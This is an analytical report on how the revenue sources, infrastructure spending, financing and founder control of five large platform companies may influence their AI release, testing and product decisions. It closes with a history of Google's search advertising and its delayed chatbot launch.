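# How advertising revenue, infrastructure spending and founder control shape the AI decisions of large platform companies

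## The companies, how they earn their money, and the decisions in question

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX are publicly traded American companies that build or sell some of the most capable AI models in use. They are platform companies because each also runs a widely used service, such as search, social media, shopping or cloud computing. Several compete to offer a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Their main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as AI laboratories and had no older business to protect.

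A platform company's older business matters because the people who make its AI decisions are also responsible for that business. An executive who approves the launch of an assistant may also have to defend advertising sales, justify data-centre spending to investors, and answer to a founder whom the other shareholders cannot outvote. One view is that these pressures lead companies to rush out models and design assistants around whatever earns money. The opposing view is that a company with steady income and a great deal to lose is able to wait, and has better reasons to do so than a laboratory that depends on its next round of funding. Much depends on where a company's money comes from, which differs widely among the five companies.

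### Where the money comes from

Alphabet owns Google and YouTube and develops the Gemini family of models. It took in $127.58 billion between July and September 2026, including $82 billion from advertising, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Google Cloud, which rents computing power to businesses and sells them AI tools and chips, brought in $30.7 billion. Cloud revenue had doubled in a year while advertising had grown 11%, so cloud supplied roughly three-fifths of Alphabet's growth and advertising about a third. An executive focused on growth might well put the cloud business first, even though advertising's larger revenue is a reason to protect search.

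Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. It showed 10% more advertisements at a 14% higher average price. Combined, those increases come to about 25%, nearly all of the growth. Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, in September. In the same quarter it launched Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, described as the company's first frontier model.

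Microsoft sells software and computing, mostly to organisations. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports revenue of $92.28 billion, including $33.17 billion from the Azure cloud computing service. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* (2026) puts search and advertising revenue at $6.6 billion. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also sells advertising, so advertising's share of revenue is somewhat higher if Microsoft counts that income elsewhere. The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026) gives a larger cloud figure, $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", which includes software subscriptions as well as Azure. Azure alone is more comparable to the computing that Amazon and SpaceX rent out.

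Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $201.9 billion, including $46.0 billion from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS rents out computing and, through its Bedrock service, sells access to other developers' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Advertising brought in $19.64 billion, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Shares Sink Over 5% on Earnings Miss*. Revenue shares are a poor guide to what Amazon depends on, because retail earns thin margins. AWS accounted for 23% of revenue but 63% of operating profit, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Advertising, at a tenth of revenue, could also contribute a far larger share of profit, but Amazon does not report its profit separately.

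SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The deal was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). The merged company owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X, and its shares began trading in June. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that $7.56 billion of its third-quarter revenue came from a segment it calls "Super Intelligence", $5.25 billion from connectivity (chiefly Starlink satellite internet), and $1.77 billion from its space business.

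Most of the revenue in SpaceX's AI segment is rent for computing capacity, paid by Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. SpaceX also attributed growth to its purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and to wider use of Grok, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. X's advertising revenue is small by comparison. MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) put it at $367 million for the second quarter, $83 million less than a year before. That was about 5% of SpaceX's revenue at the time. SpaceX's total revenue has nearly doubled since, so X's share will have fallen unless its ad sales grew as fast.

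Divided out, the figures for July to September 2026 look like this:

| Company | Total revenue | Share from advertising | Share from cloud services | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | 64% | 24% | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together |
| Meta | $64.6bn | About 98% | 2% at most | Founder Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | $92.3bn | About 7% | 36% (Azure); 69% with software subscriptions | No controlling shareholder |
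| Amazon | $201.9bn | 10% | 23% | No controlling shareholder |
| SpaceX | $14.6bn | About 5% (second quarter) | 52% at most, mainly leased computing | Founder Elon Musk |

### Terms from finance and governance

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and servers. Free cash flow is the cash its operations produce minus capex. Meta's operations produced $32.79 billion in the quarter and its capex was $34.91 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion. A company with negative free cash flow must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

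Heavy spending reduces cash immediately but reduces reported profit gradually, through depreciation, which is the share of an asset's cost that a company charges against profit in each year of the asset's assumed useful life. If a company pays $10 billion for servers and assumes they will last five years, the cash leaves at once, but profit falls by $2 billion in each of the five years. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly charge and makes each year's profit look better.

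Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own revenue, costs or capital expenditure (capex). Microsoft, for instance, forecast capex of $50 billion for one quarter and spent $45.2 billion. It lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 from $175 billion in July to about $170 billion in October.

Serving cost is the computing cost of answering users' requests, separate from the cost of training a model, and it rises with use. Alphabet said its developer interfaces for AI models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (units of text) a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Every answer from a free assistant costs its owner money, which has to come from advertising, subscriptions or some other part of the business.

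Dual-class shares give one class of share more votes than another. Founders who keep the high-vote class can own a minority of a company and still be its controlling shareholder, meaning a person or group that can decide shareholder votes alone. Independent shareholders are the other shareholders who have no ties to the controller. Some companies adopt a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time or an event such as the founder's departure. Meta is adding a class of shares with no votes in January 2027, so that it can issue shares to raise money, pay staff and buy companies without reducing Zuckerberg's control.

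### The decisions

Income and control matter here only as far as they reach choices about AI. Five choices recur.

- Whether and when to release a model. Google delayed a flagship model in July, faced questions about whether it was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and has released models faster since, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).
- In what form to release it. A company can put a model in a public app, sell access to developers, restrict it to approved users, or release open weights, which means handing over the model's parameters so that others can run and modify it on their own machines. When Alphabet announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, it said that a selected group of cyber defenders would get it first.
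- What to tune the assistant to do: how long to keep a conversation going, what to remember about the user, which products to mention, when to refuse. Meta says that its AI investments already bring in substantial extra advertising revenue, partly through stronger engagement and better recommendations. That claim concerns its existing advertising business, and whether Meta tunes Muse towards the same ends is a separate question.
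- Who gets the computing power. Meta told investors that it could divide its capacity between training models, growing the core business and supporting new products. Capacity is scarce even for the biggest spenders: Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that $220 billion of capital spending would still not let it meet this year's demand, as Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* notes. A chip that serves a paying customer is unavailable to the company's own researchers, including those who work on safety. SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok.
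- How much testing comes before launch, who does it, and which results can stop the launch. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Launch dates and staffing determine how thoroughly a company can carry the policy out.

### Why causes are hard to show

Google's quicker pace since July is a fair example of the difficulty. TechCentral.ie connects it with doubts about Google's standing against its rivals. Over the same months, though, growth in search revenue slowed from 17% to 12%, and Alphabet spent more cash than its businesses generated. Any of these could have made managers hurry, or engineers may simply have fixed whatever had held up the July model. Nobody can observe what Google's release schedule would be if it sold no advertising, and the causes also affect one another. Competition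 drives up spending on computing, the spending increases the need for income, and the new AI products change the search business that pays for them.

Internal documents provide the closest evidence of a company's reasons. Emails, launch reviews and records of product experiments date from the time of the decision, and their writers were mostly not addressing the public. They can prove that managers weighed a consideration and, occasionally, that it settled the matter. But outsiders usually see only the documents that someone with a case to make has selected, through a lawsuit or a leak, and one employee's memo may not give the company's reason. A settlement can also spare a company a trial at which more of its files would become public. In August, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to resolve litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health for up to about $18.59 billion.

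Sworn testimony and company filings are strong evidence of plain facts, such as how much a company earned, who holds the votes, and what a manager knew on a given date, because the law punishes lies in both. They are much weaker evidence of motive, because witnesses choose what to emphasize and lawyers write the risk warnings in filings to cover almost anything that might go wrong. For example, SpaceX has cautioned that its AI unit needs sustained investment before it can make consistent profits. This warning establishes that SpaceX disclosed the pressure, but it cannot establish that the pressure changed any product's launch date.

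Executives' stated reasons rank below both as evidence. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told analysts to think of its investment as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise". Microsoft's head of investor relations attributed the shortfall in its capital spending to late deliveries of outside capacity and denied any change of plan. Both explanations may well be true, but they are also what investors would like to hear, and on their own they show only which reason each company chose to give. A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight, such as Meta's admission that spending on its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, will take longer to pay off than spending on its core business.

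Evidence from timing is easy to find, and people rely on it too heavily. It can rule out an explanation, since a cause cannot follow its effect, but even that test needs care. For example, Alphabet published its weak advertising figures in late October, about a month after launching Gemini 4. Weak advertising sales could still have influenced the launch, because Google's managers would have seen the figures long before investors did.

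Comparison between firms is the weakest source of evidence here, even though the five depend on advertising to very different degrees. Five cases are few, and the two companies that earn most of their money from advertising, Alphabet and Meta, are also controlled by their founders, while Microsoft and Amazon have neither feature. A difference between these pairs could therefore come from advertising or from founder control. Only SpaceX has a controlling founder and little advertising, but its decisions may also reflect traits peculiar to Elon Musk. The five are also not independent of one another. Alphabet owns a stake in SpaceX and rents computing from it, Meta has signed a new agreement with AWS, and Anthropic is a customer of both Google and SpaceX.

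Competition between AI laboratories makes the effects of advertising revenue, infrastructure spending and founder control hard to isolate, because it puts pressure on every developer, whatever its source of income. Even in Meta's case for its non-voting shares, the committee of independent directors cited the scale of investment "required to compete". Anthropic faces the same competition, although it sells access to models and has no search or social media business to defend. If Anthropic and Google both shorten their testing, advertising is a poor explanation for that shared decision.

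The confounding is probably worst for release dates and the length of testing, because a race and a need for revenue both favour speed. It should be milder for how companies tune their assistants, because a race gives a company reason to make its assistant more useful and popular, but no obvious reason to make it favour an advertiser's product over a better one. If Meta's and Google's assistants favoured advertisers' products in this way and Microsoft's did not, advertising would be a much better explanation than the race. An internal document that gave a revenue target as the reason would strengthen that explanation further.

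## How infrastructure spending becomes pressure to show returns

The pressure builds in stages. A company commits to spending, pays out the cash, and then deducts the cost from reported profit over several years. Meanwhile, it may have to raise money from outside. Investors react to each quarter's results, and managers respond with promises about revenue. Meta's results for July to September 2026 make this process easier to follow than before, because Meta had joined Alphabet and Amazon in spending more cash than its operations produce.

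### Commitments and cash

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of about $730 billion in total for 2026, using the midpoint of each company's range. Amazon plans to spend the most. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company spent $128 billion in 2025, announced in February that it would spend $200 billion in 2026, and raised that figure to $220 billion in July. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, so not all of it is for AI. Alphabet raised its plan in July from around $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and kept that range in October (TheWrap, 2026). Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion, about twice what it expected to spend in 2025.

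Yearly guidance covers only part of what the companies have committed to spend. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. That is a little over two years of Alphabet's revenue at its present rate. Long contracts are hard to reverse if demand falls short, so a manager who inherits them has a strong reason to find the revenue to cover them.

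Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.12 billion from $10.63 billion a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI盛宴突然变成融资考验！Meta领跌科技股，信用市场发出危险信号* (2026). It was the company's first quarter of negative free cash flow since 2012, according to CNA's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*. Revenue grew 26%, so falling sales did not cause the drop.

Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion in cash and its capex was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, compared with plus $24.6 billion a year earlier. IBTimes UK points to two things that made the quarter look worse than usual: Alphabet paid $5.2 billion towards a 2018 European Commission fine, and it built up its inventory of TPUs, the AI chips it sells. Without the fine, the shortfall would have been about $3.9 billion. But if capex had stayed at the previous year's level of about $24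 billion, Alphabet would have had about $18 billion left even after paying the fine.

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September, 29% more than in the year before, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. The difference between operating and free cash flow implies that Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of asset sales and incentives.

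Microsoft is the exception, reporting free cash flow of $18.6 billion for the quarter on capex of $45.2 billion. Its free cash flow can't be calculated from its capex as Alphabet's can, because Microsoft's capex includes leased equipment and goods it has received but not yet paid for. Microsoft expects capex of $50 billion next quarter and positive cash flow for the full financial year, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

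None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta held $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, which would cover a shortfall of $2.12 billion a quarter for almost ten years. Alphabet held $265.1 billion. The pressure on managers at this stage comes from doubts about what the spending will earn, which grow as the spending starts to show up in reported profits.

### How the cost reaches profit

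To illustrate the delay, suppose a company spends $140 billion in one year, the middle of Meta's range. It spends 60% on servers that last 5.5 years and 40% on buildings that last 25, and spreads each cost evenly over the asset's life. The split and the building life are assumptions.

- Servers: $84 billion ÷ 5.5 = $15.3 billion a year.
- Buildings: $56 billion ÷ 25 = $2.2 billion a year.
- Total depreciation: about $17.5 billion a year.

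Depreciation therefore reduces the first full year's profit by only an eighth of the cash spent. If the servers last three years instead, their yearly charge rises to $28 billion and the total yearly charge to about $30 billion.

Meta's operating profit for the quarter, before a legal charge of $9.9 billion, was $22.9 billion, or about $91.5 billion at a yearly rate. The lower depreciation charge equals roughly a fifth of that profit and the higher one a third, and both come on top of the charges for equipment bought earlier. After three years of such spending, the yearly charge would be about $52 billion with the longer server life and $91 billion with the shorter one. Depreciation would take that much of Meta's profit only if revenue stood still, but this calculation gives some idea of how much growth the spending requires.

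The companies all report assumed server lives of more than three years. Alphabet lengthened its assumption from four years to six in 2023. At the start of 2025, Meta set the assumed life of most of its servers at 5.5 years, while Amazon cut the figure for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Experts cited in CNA's *Meta shares slide, default insurance hits record as AI spending alarms investors* also expect AI chips to last five or six years, and warn that replacing them will require another round of spending. The three-year case is best read as a test of what happens if these assumptions are wrong. Changing the assumed life doesn't change cash flow, but if chips stop producing revenue early, they have to bring in more each year to recover their purchase price.

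About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on such short-lived equipment, including processors and graphics chips, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters and half of capex a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The news agency interprets the change as a preference for equipment that can produce revenue quickly. The change also brings the cost forward. If three-quarters of the $140 billion goes on servers, the yearly charge in the illustration rises from $17.5 billion to $20.5 billion.

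Alphabet presented faster cloud growth in its spring-quarter results as proof that its investment was paying off. Marek Pokorný, an analyst at the Czech investment firm Portu, told the Czech news agency ČTK (via iDNES.cz) that this argument was legitimate but incomplete, because part of the growth came from capacity whose depreciation would not fully reduce profits until later years. Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded its operating profit for the first time that quarter. It did so again in the summer quarter, when operating profit was $40.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

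When new capacity starts running, most of its cost has yet to be deducted from profit. New revenue that arrives during this period can cover the charges as they come, but if it arrives later, managers have to explain several years of falling margins. I expect this to make them favor product launches that can earn revenue sooner.

### Money from outside

Alphabet raised $62 billion from shares and $49 billion from bonds in two quarters. It raised $49.6 billion by issuing shares in June and another $20.3 billion from bonds, according to iDNES.cz. Between July and September it raised $28.7 billion more from bonds and $12.4 billion from an at-the-market programme, under which a company sells new shares gradually at the market price. The $41.1 billion raised in those three months was more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet seems to be raising money well ahead of need, which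 fits the size of its commitments.

Meta first raised money from lenders and partners. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds. The same month it formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build a data centre called Hyperion in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds took 80% of the venture and Meta took 20%, and Meta agreed to rent the finished site. Such an arrangement replaces much of the building cost in the tenant's capex with rent, so capex alone can understate what a company has committed to pay.

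Meta will create non-voting stock in January as its next source of money. According to CNA, the company said selling these shares could raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and help it avoid debt that might hurt its credit rating. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) explains that new shares dilute the stake of existing owners, while borrowing adds expense and risk.

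Microsoft has so far needed neither. It repaid $4.85 billion of debt during the quarter, according to ChannelNews, and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

### How investors reacted

Meta's shares have fallen after most of its recent results. NDTV Profit's *Meta’s Higher Spending In Pursuit of AI Payoff Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that the shares dropped about 8% in after-hours trading in October 2025, when the company said that capex would be "notably larger" in 2026. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a repost of a market commentary and so a weak source, puts the eventual fall at 11%. In January 2026 the shares rose about 10% because investors liked Meta's sales forecast, even though the company had just announced a far bigger budget. The same commentary gives falls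 of 9% and 8% after the next two reports. In October 2026 the shares closed 7% lower the day after the results.

Lenders were also uneasy. The price of a five-year credit default swap on Meta, which pays out if the company defaults on its debt, reached a record 114.79 basis points, or about $115,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities told CNA that the rise might be due more to banks hedging their loans to Meta than to a real risk of default.

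Spending is a convincing explanation for the 7% fall in Meta's shares in October 2026, because the company's revenue had beaten forecasts. According to Freedom Bunker, the shares rose after the results, then lost almost all of that gain once Susan Li, the finance chief, warned that serving more Muse users would need significant investment. But Meta's own plans probably don't explain the whole fall, because investors were selling AI shares generally. Amazon fell 3.7% in the same day's trading and Alphabet more than 2%.

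Alphabet's fall a week later is harder to interpret. Reports put the after-hours drop at between 8% and 11%, depending on when they were written. Alphabet had missed forecasts for advertising revenue, profit and free cash flow, and an $8.7 billion loss on investments including SpaceX had reduced profit. Investors could have sold because they disliked the spending or because they worried about search.

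| Company | Capex plan for 2026 | Latest free cash flow | Share price after October 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195bn–$205bn | −$9.1bn (quarter) | Down 8–11% after hours |
| Amazon | About $220bn | −$42.4bn (12 months) | Down about 7% after hours |
| Meta | $135bn–$145bn | −$2.12bn (quarter) | Down 7% at the next close |
| Microsoft | About $170bn | +$18.6bn (quarter) | Up about 3–5% after hours |

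Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow, and the only one whose shares rose. Four companies in one month are too small a sample to show whether the cash flow caused the rise, particularly because Microsoft also beat forecasts for cloud sales and Amazon's shares fell after it gave a cautious sales outlook for the holiday season.

### Why signed orders change the question

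Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. Google's cloud division had a backlog of $514 billion in the summer. Managers with orders like these can tell investors who will use a new data centre and roughly what those customers will pay. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit has already risen from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, and that of AWS from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

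Investors in a cloud company therefore tend to ask whether it can build fast enough and whether its customers can pay. Customers' ability to pay is a serious concern because some of the biggest are AI laboratories that themselves depend on investors. Alphabet and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. If funding for AI fell sharply, orders and the value of those stakes could fall together. Pokorný also cautioned that a backlog indicates future returns but does not prove that any have already been made.

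Meta has no cloud business of that size, so it has to explain what its capacity will earn before anyone has agreed to pay for it. Mint (2025) described this difference after Meta's October 2025 results, when analysts pressed its executives on how the spending would pay off. Zuckerberg answered that the existing business could profitably use much more computing power and that AI recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5%. He said that if Meta still built too much, it could find a way to sell the excess.

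The first of these answers has held up reasonably well, since Meta's advertising revenue grew 26% in the latest quarter, but it applies to only part of the spending. The AI laboratory will take longer to pay off, as Meta has admitted, and Muse has to generate revenue itself or make the other apps more profitable. A cloud company can satisfy investors by renting its chips to outside AI developers, while Meta depends much more on revenue from its own models and assistant.

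### What managers promise

Some promises are easier for investors to check than others. Amazon's Andy Jassy forecast that AWS revenue would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise AWS's annual revenue from its current rate of $184 billion to about $360 billion. Investors will be able to compare each quarter's sales with that forecast, and a shortfall would be embarrassing for a company that has already spent the money on infrastructure.

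Meta has made softer commitments. It expects strong revenue growth throughout 2027 but has given no range, and it has not said how much it will spend that year, only that it plans to "continue investing aggressively". Li promised to improve Meta's computing efficiency more than tenfold over the next year. Meta also expects losses at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, to shrink from $18–19 billion in 2026 to around $15 billion in 2027 as it shifts investment, mainly to AI.

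Alphabet said that its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027 and left the details for its next results. Sundar Pichai pointed to usage, including a billion users of the Gemini app and the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Early on, user numbers are easier to show than profits, and a company that relies on them has a reason to put its assistant in front of as many people as possible.

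Oracle, a cloud company outside the group studied here, said that its capex would peak in this financial year and the next, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional AI financing through fiscal 2030, according to CNA. The price of insuring its debt had been close to a record. The timing suggests that outside finance can limit spending when a company has less cash of its own, though it does not prove that lenders forced Oracle to make these commitments.

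### Do managers overspend or think too short-term?

Two well-known theories of corporate finance give opposite accounts of how investors affect a company. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with spare cash waste it on poor projects instead of returning it to shareholders, because running a larger company gives them power and prestige. His main example was the oil industry, which kept exploring when the expected returns no longer justified it. He argued that debt helps because interest payments leave managers with less cash to waste.

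Jeremy Stein worried about the reverse in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers care about today's share price, and investors use today's earnings to judge the company's future. Managers can raise those earnings by giving up worthwhile investment that investors cannot see. Investors expect this and allow for it in the price, so nobody is fooled. But a manager who refused would look worse than the rest, so they all give up some worthwhile investment.

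Jensen's theory fits Meta better than it fits the others. For years a very profitable advertising business paid for projects with distant returns, including Reality Labs, and Zuckerberg's stated aim in 2025 was to avoid "underinvesting". Meta's preference for new shares over debt also fits, because the shares will carry neither interest payments nor votes. Meta's negative free cash flow does not rule out the theory, because Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after funding every project worth more than it costs. If much of Meta's capex is poor investment, the company still has free cash in his sense and is spending it. There is no evidence yet that the projects are poor, and there will be none for several years. At Microsoft and Amazon, large orders and rising cloud profits make waste a less likely explanation.

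Stein's theory appears to fail here. Meta's shares fell sharply after the third quarter of 2025, yet its capex in the same quarter of 2026 was 80% higher. It also raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range again after the share price falls of spring and summer. Alphabet kept its plans as well, though it issued its guidance just before the October fall and has had little time to respond. Founder control may help explain Meta's persistence, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon has no controlling shareholder and has also kept to its plan.

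But capex is a poor test of Stein's idea. Companies publish their capex every quarter, whereas Stein describes managers cutting spending that investors cannot see. Capex also has little effect on current profit, for the reasons in the depreciation example, while salaries and most research costs reduce profit immediately. A manager who wanted to protect both the data centres and this year's earnings would look for savings in staff and in projects without a near-term product. Meta's figures are consistent with that. Its workforce shrank by nearly 12,000 people, or 15%, in a year while its capex rose. But Meta could equally have cut jobs because it was retreating from virtual reality or because AI tools now do some of the work, and the totals are not broken down by team.

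Selling shares gives even a controlling founder a reason to care about their price. At $655, roughly where Meta traded on the day of the October fall, raising $100 billion takes about 153 million shares. At a price 10% lower it takes 170 million, which leaves every existing owner, including Zuckerberg, with a smaller part of the company. While advertising covered all of Meta's spending, he could ignore a falling share price with little consequence. A company that hopes to raise hundreds of billions of dollars by selling shares has more to gain from a product that impresses investors before the next sale.

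So far, the companies' infrastructure plans have kept growing, but the pressure has changed how they pay for them and what else they are willing to cut. It has probably also given new AI products less time to show returns. The evidence for this is thinner and consists of Microsoft's shift towards equipment that earns revenue sooner, Jassy's forecasts with dates attached, and Meta's need to find a way to earn income from Muse. A company that will not reduce its spending has to earn more, which it can do by releasing products earlier, charging more for them or selling more advertising around them.

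## Why search advertising slowed and then sped up Google's AI products

Search and closely related advertising brought in $63.35 billion between July and September 2026, about half of Alphabet's revenue. Google's founders had serious doubts about this business before they entered it. In 1998, as graduate students at Stanford, Brin and Page presented a prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix on "Advertising and Mixed Motives", they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. For example, the prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a company that sold phone advertisements would struggle to defend that result to its advertisers.

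In the appendix, Brin and Page also argued that a better search engine reduces people's need for advertisements, because they find what they want without them, and that this erodes the income that pays for the engine. An AI system that answers the question outright is close to the extreme case of this argument. Battelle (2007) reprinted the appendix in *For What It's Worth* after noticing that the number of advertisements in Google's results was gradually rising.

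Internal emails made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google are better evidence of how the company behaved than a forecast from 1998. In early 2019 search revenue was running below target, and managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, complained that his team was becoming too involved with advertising. He also pointed out that Google could easily increase the number of queries by making search worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. The emails prove that pressure to raise revenue reached the people who designed search and that at least one of them objected, but they don't prove that Google made search worse. In 2020 Google replaced Gomes with Prabhakar Raghavan, who had been running its advertising business, for reasons the emails don't establish.

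### How a search earns money

Search advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

Revenue = queries × share of queries with ads × ad clicks per query with ads × price per click

Suppose people make 1,000 searches, Google shows ads on 20% of them, one in five of those searches leads to an ad click, and each click costs the advertiser $1. The 200 searches with ads produce 40 clicks and $40, or an average of 4 cents across all 1,000 searches. These inputs are invented, but the average is realistic. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, and its 2024 search revenue was $198 billion, or just under 4 cents a search.

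A direct AI answer can push each of the four numbers either way.

| Factor | Why an AI answer could lower it | Why an AI answer could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | One answer can replace several searches | People ask harder questions and add follow-ups |
| Share with ads | Many questions are exploratory, with nothing obvious to sell | Google can match ads to the whole conversation |
| Ad clicks per query with ads | The answer may leave no reason to click, and has room for fewer ads | An ad inside the answer is hard to miss |
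| Price per click | People who are still exploring are less likely to buy | The answer may narrow the choice and send readier buyers |

According to Rijo, paid clicks rose 8% in the summer quarter of 2026 and the price per click rose 4%. Together, these increases amount to 12.3% growth, which matches the reported 12% rise in search revenue. The click count also includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Because Google does not publish the number of queries or the share that show ads, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in clicks came from people searching more.

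### Why a successful firm may wait, and then hurry

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Suppose an established firm makes $10 billion a year from a product, and a better product would make $12 billion. A newcomer that launches the better product gains the full $12 billion, but the established firm gains only $2 billion because it gives up the $10 billion it was already making. If the launch costs $3 billion a year, only the newcomer has a financial reason to go ahead.

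This calculation assumes that the old profits are safe if the established firm does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). If a rival is about to launch and would cut the established firm's profit to $4 billion, launching first and earning $12 billion is worth $8 billion to the established firm. The rival would have to share the market and might gain only $5 billion, so the established firm has more to lose from delay. It would gain even from launching a product that makes less than the old one, say $9 billion, because the alternative is now $4 billion.

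So the same advertising income can slow a company down while its managers think that income is safe, then speed it up once they think it is threatened. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, search advertising brought in about $162 billion, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue. Microsoft's search and news advertising brought in under $12 billion in its 2022 financial year, about 6% of its revenue. If the theory is right, Microsoft should have been more willing than Google to put a chatbot into search, and Google should have sped up once another company did so.

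### LaMDA, Bing chat and Bard

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It described Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023) that executives had turned down repeated requests from Meena's developers to open it to outsiders or build it into Google's voice assistant. Two of the main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

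OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, presented a chatbot inside its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the *Financial Times* that profit margins in search would now fall permanently, and that search income was extra for Microsoft while Google had to defend all of its own. This is nearly a textbook statement of the replacement effect, although Nadella was promoting a product and had reason to describe his rival as trapped.

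Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft's event. In a promotional clip, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The error itself did not affect Google's income, so investors were more likely reacting to signs that Google had fallen behind and that Microsoft now had a plausible way to take searches from it. Google opened Bard to users in the US and UK on 21 March, on a separate site from its search engine.

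Google attributed the delay to concerns about accuracy and reputation. *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* (2022), by Jennifer Elias of CNBC, describes a staff meeting two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that people relied on Google's answers and that mistakes would hurt it more than a start-up. They were answering a question about whether Google had missed its chance, so they had a reason to prefer a flattering explanation. But the danger they described was real. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after its release, because it stated falsehoods confidently.

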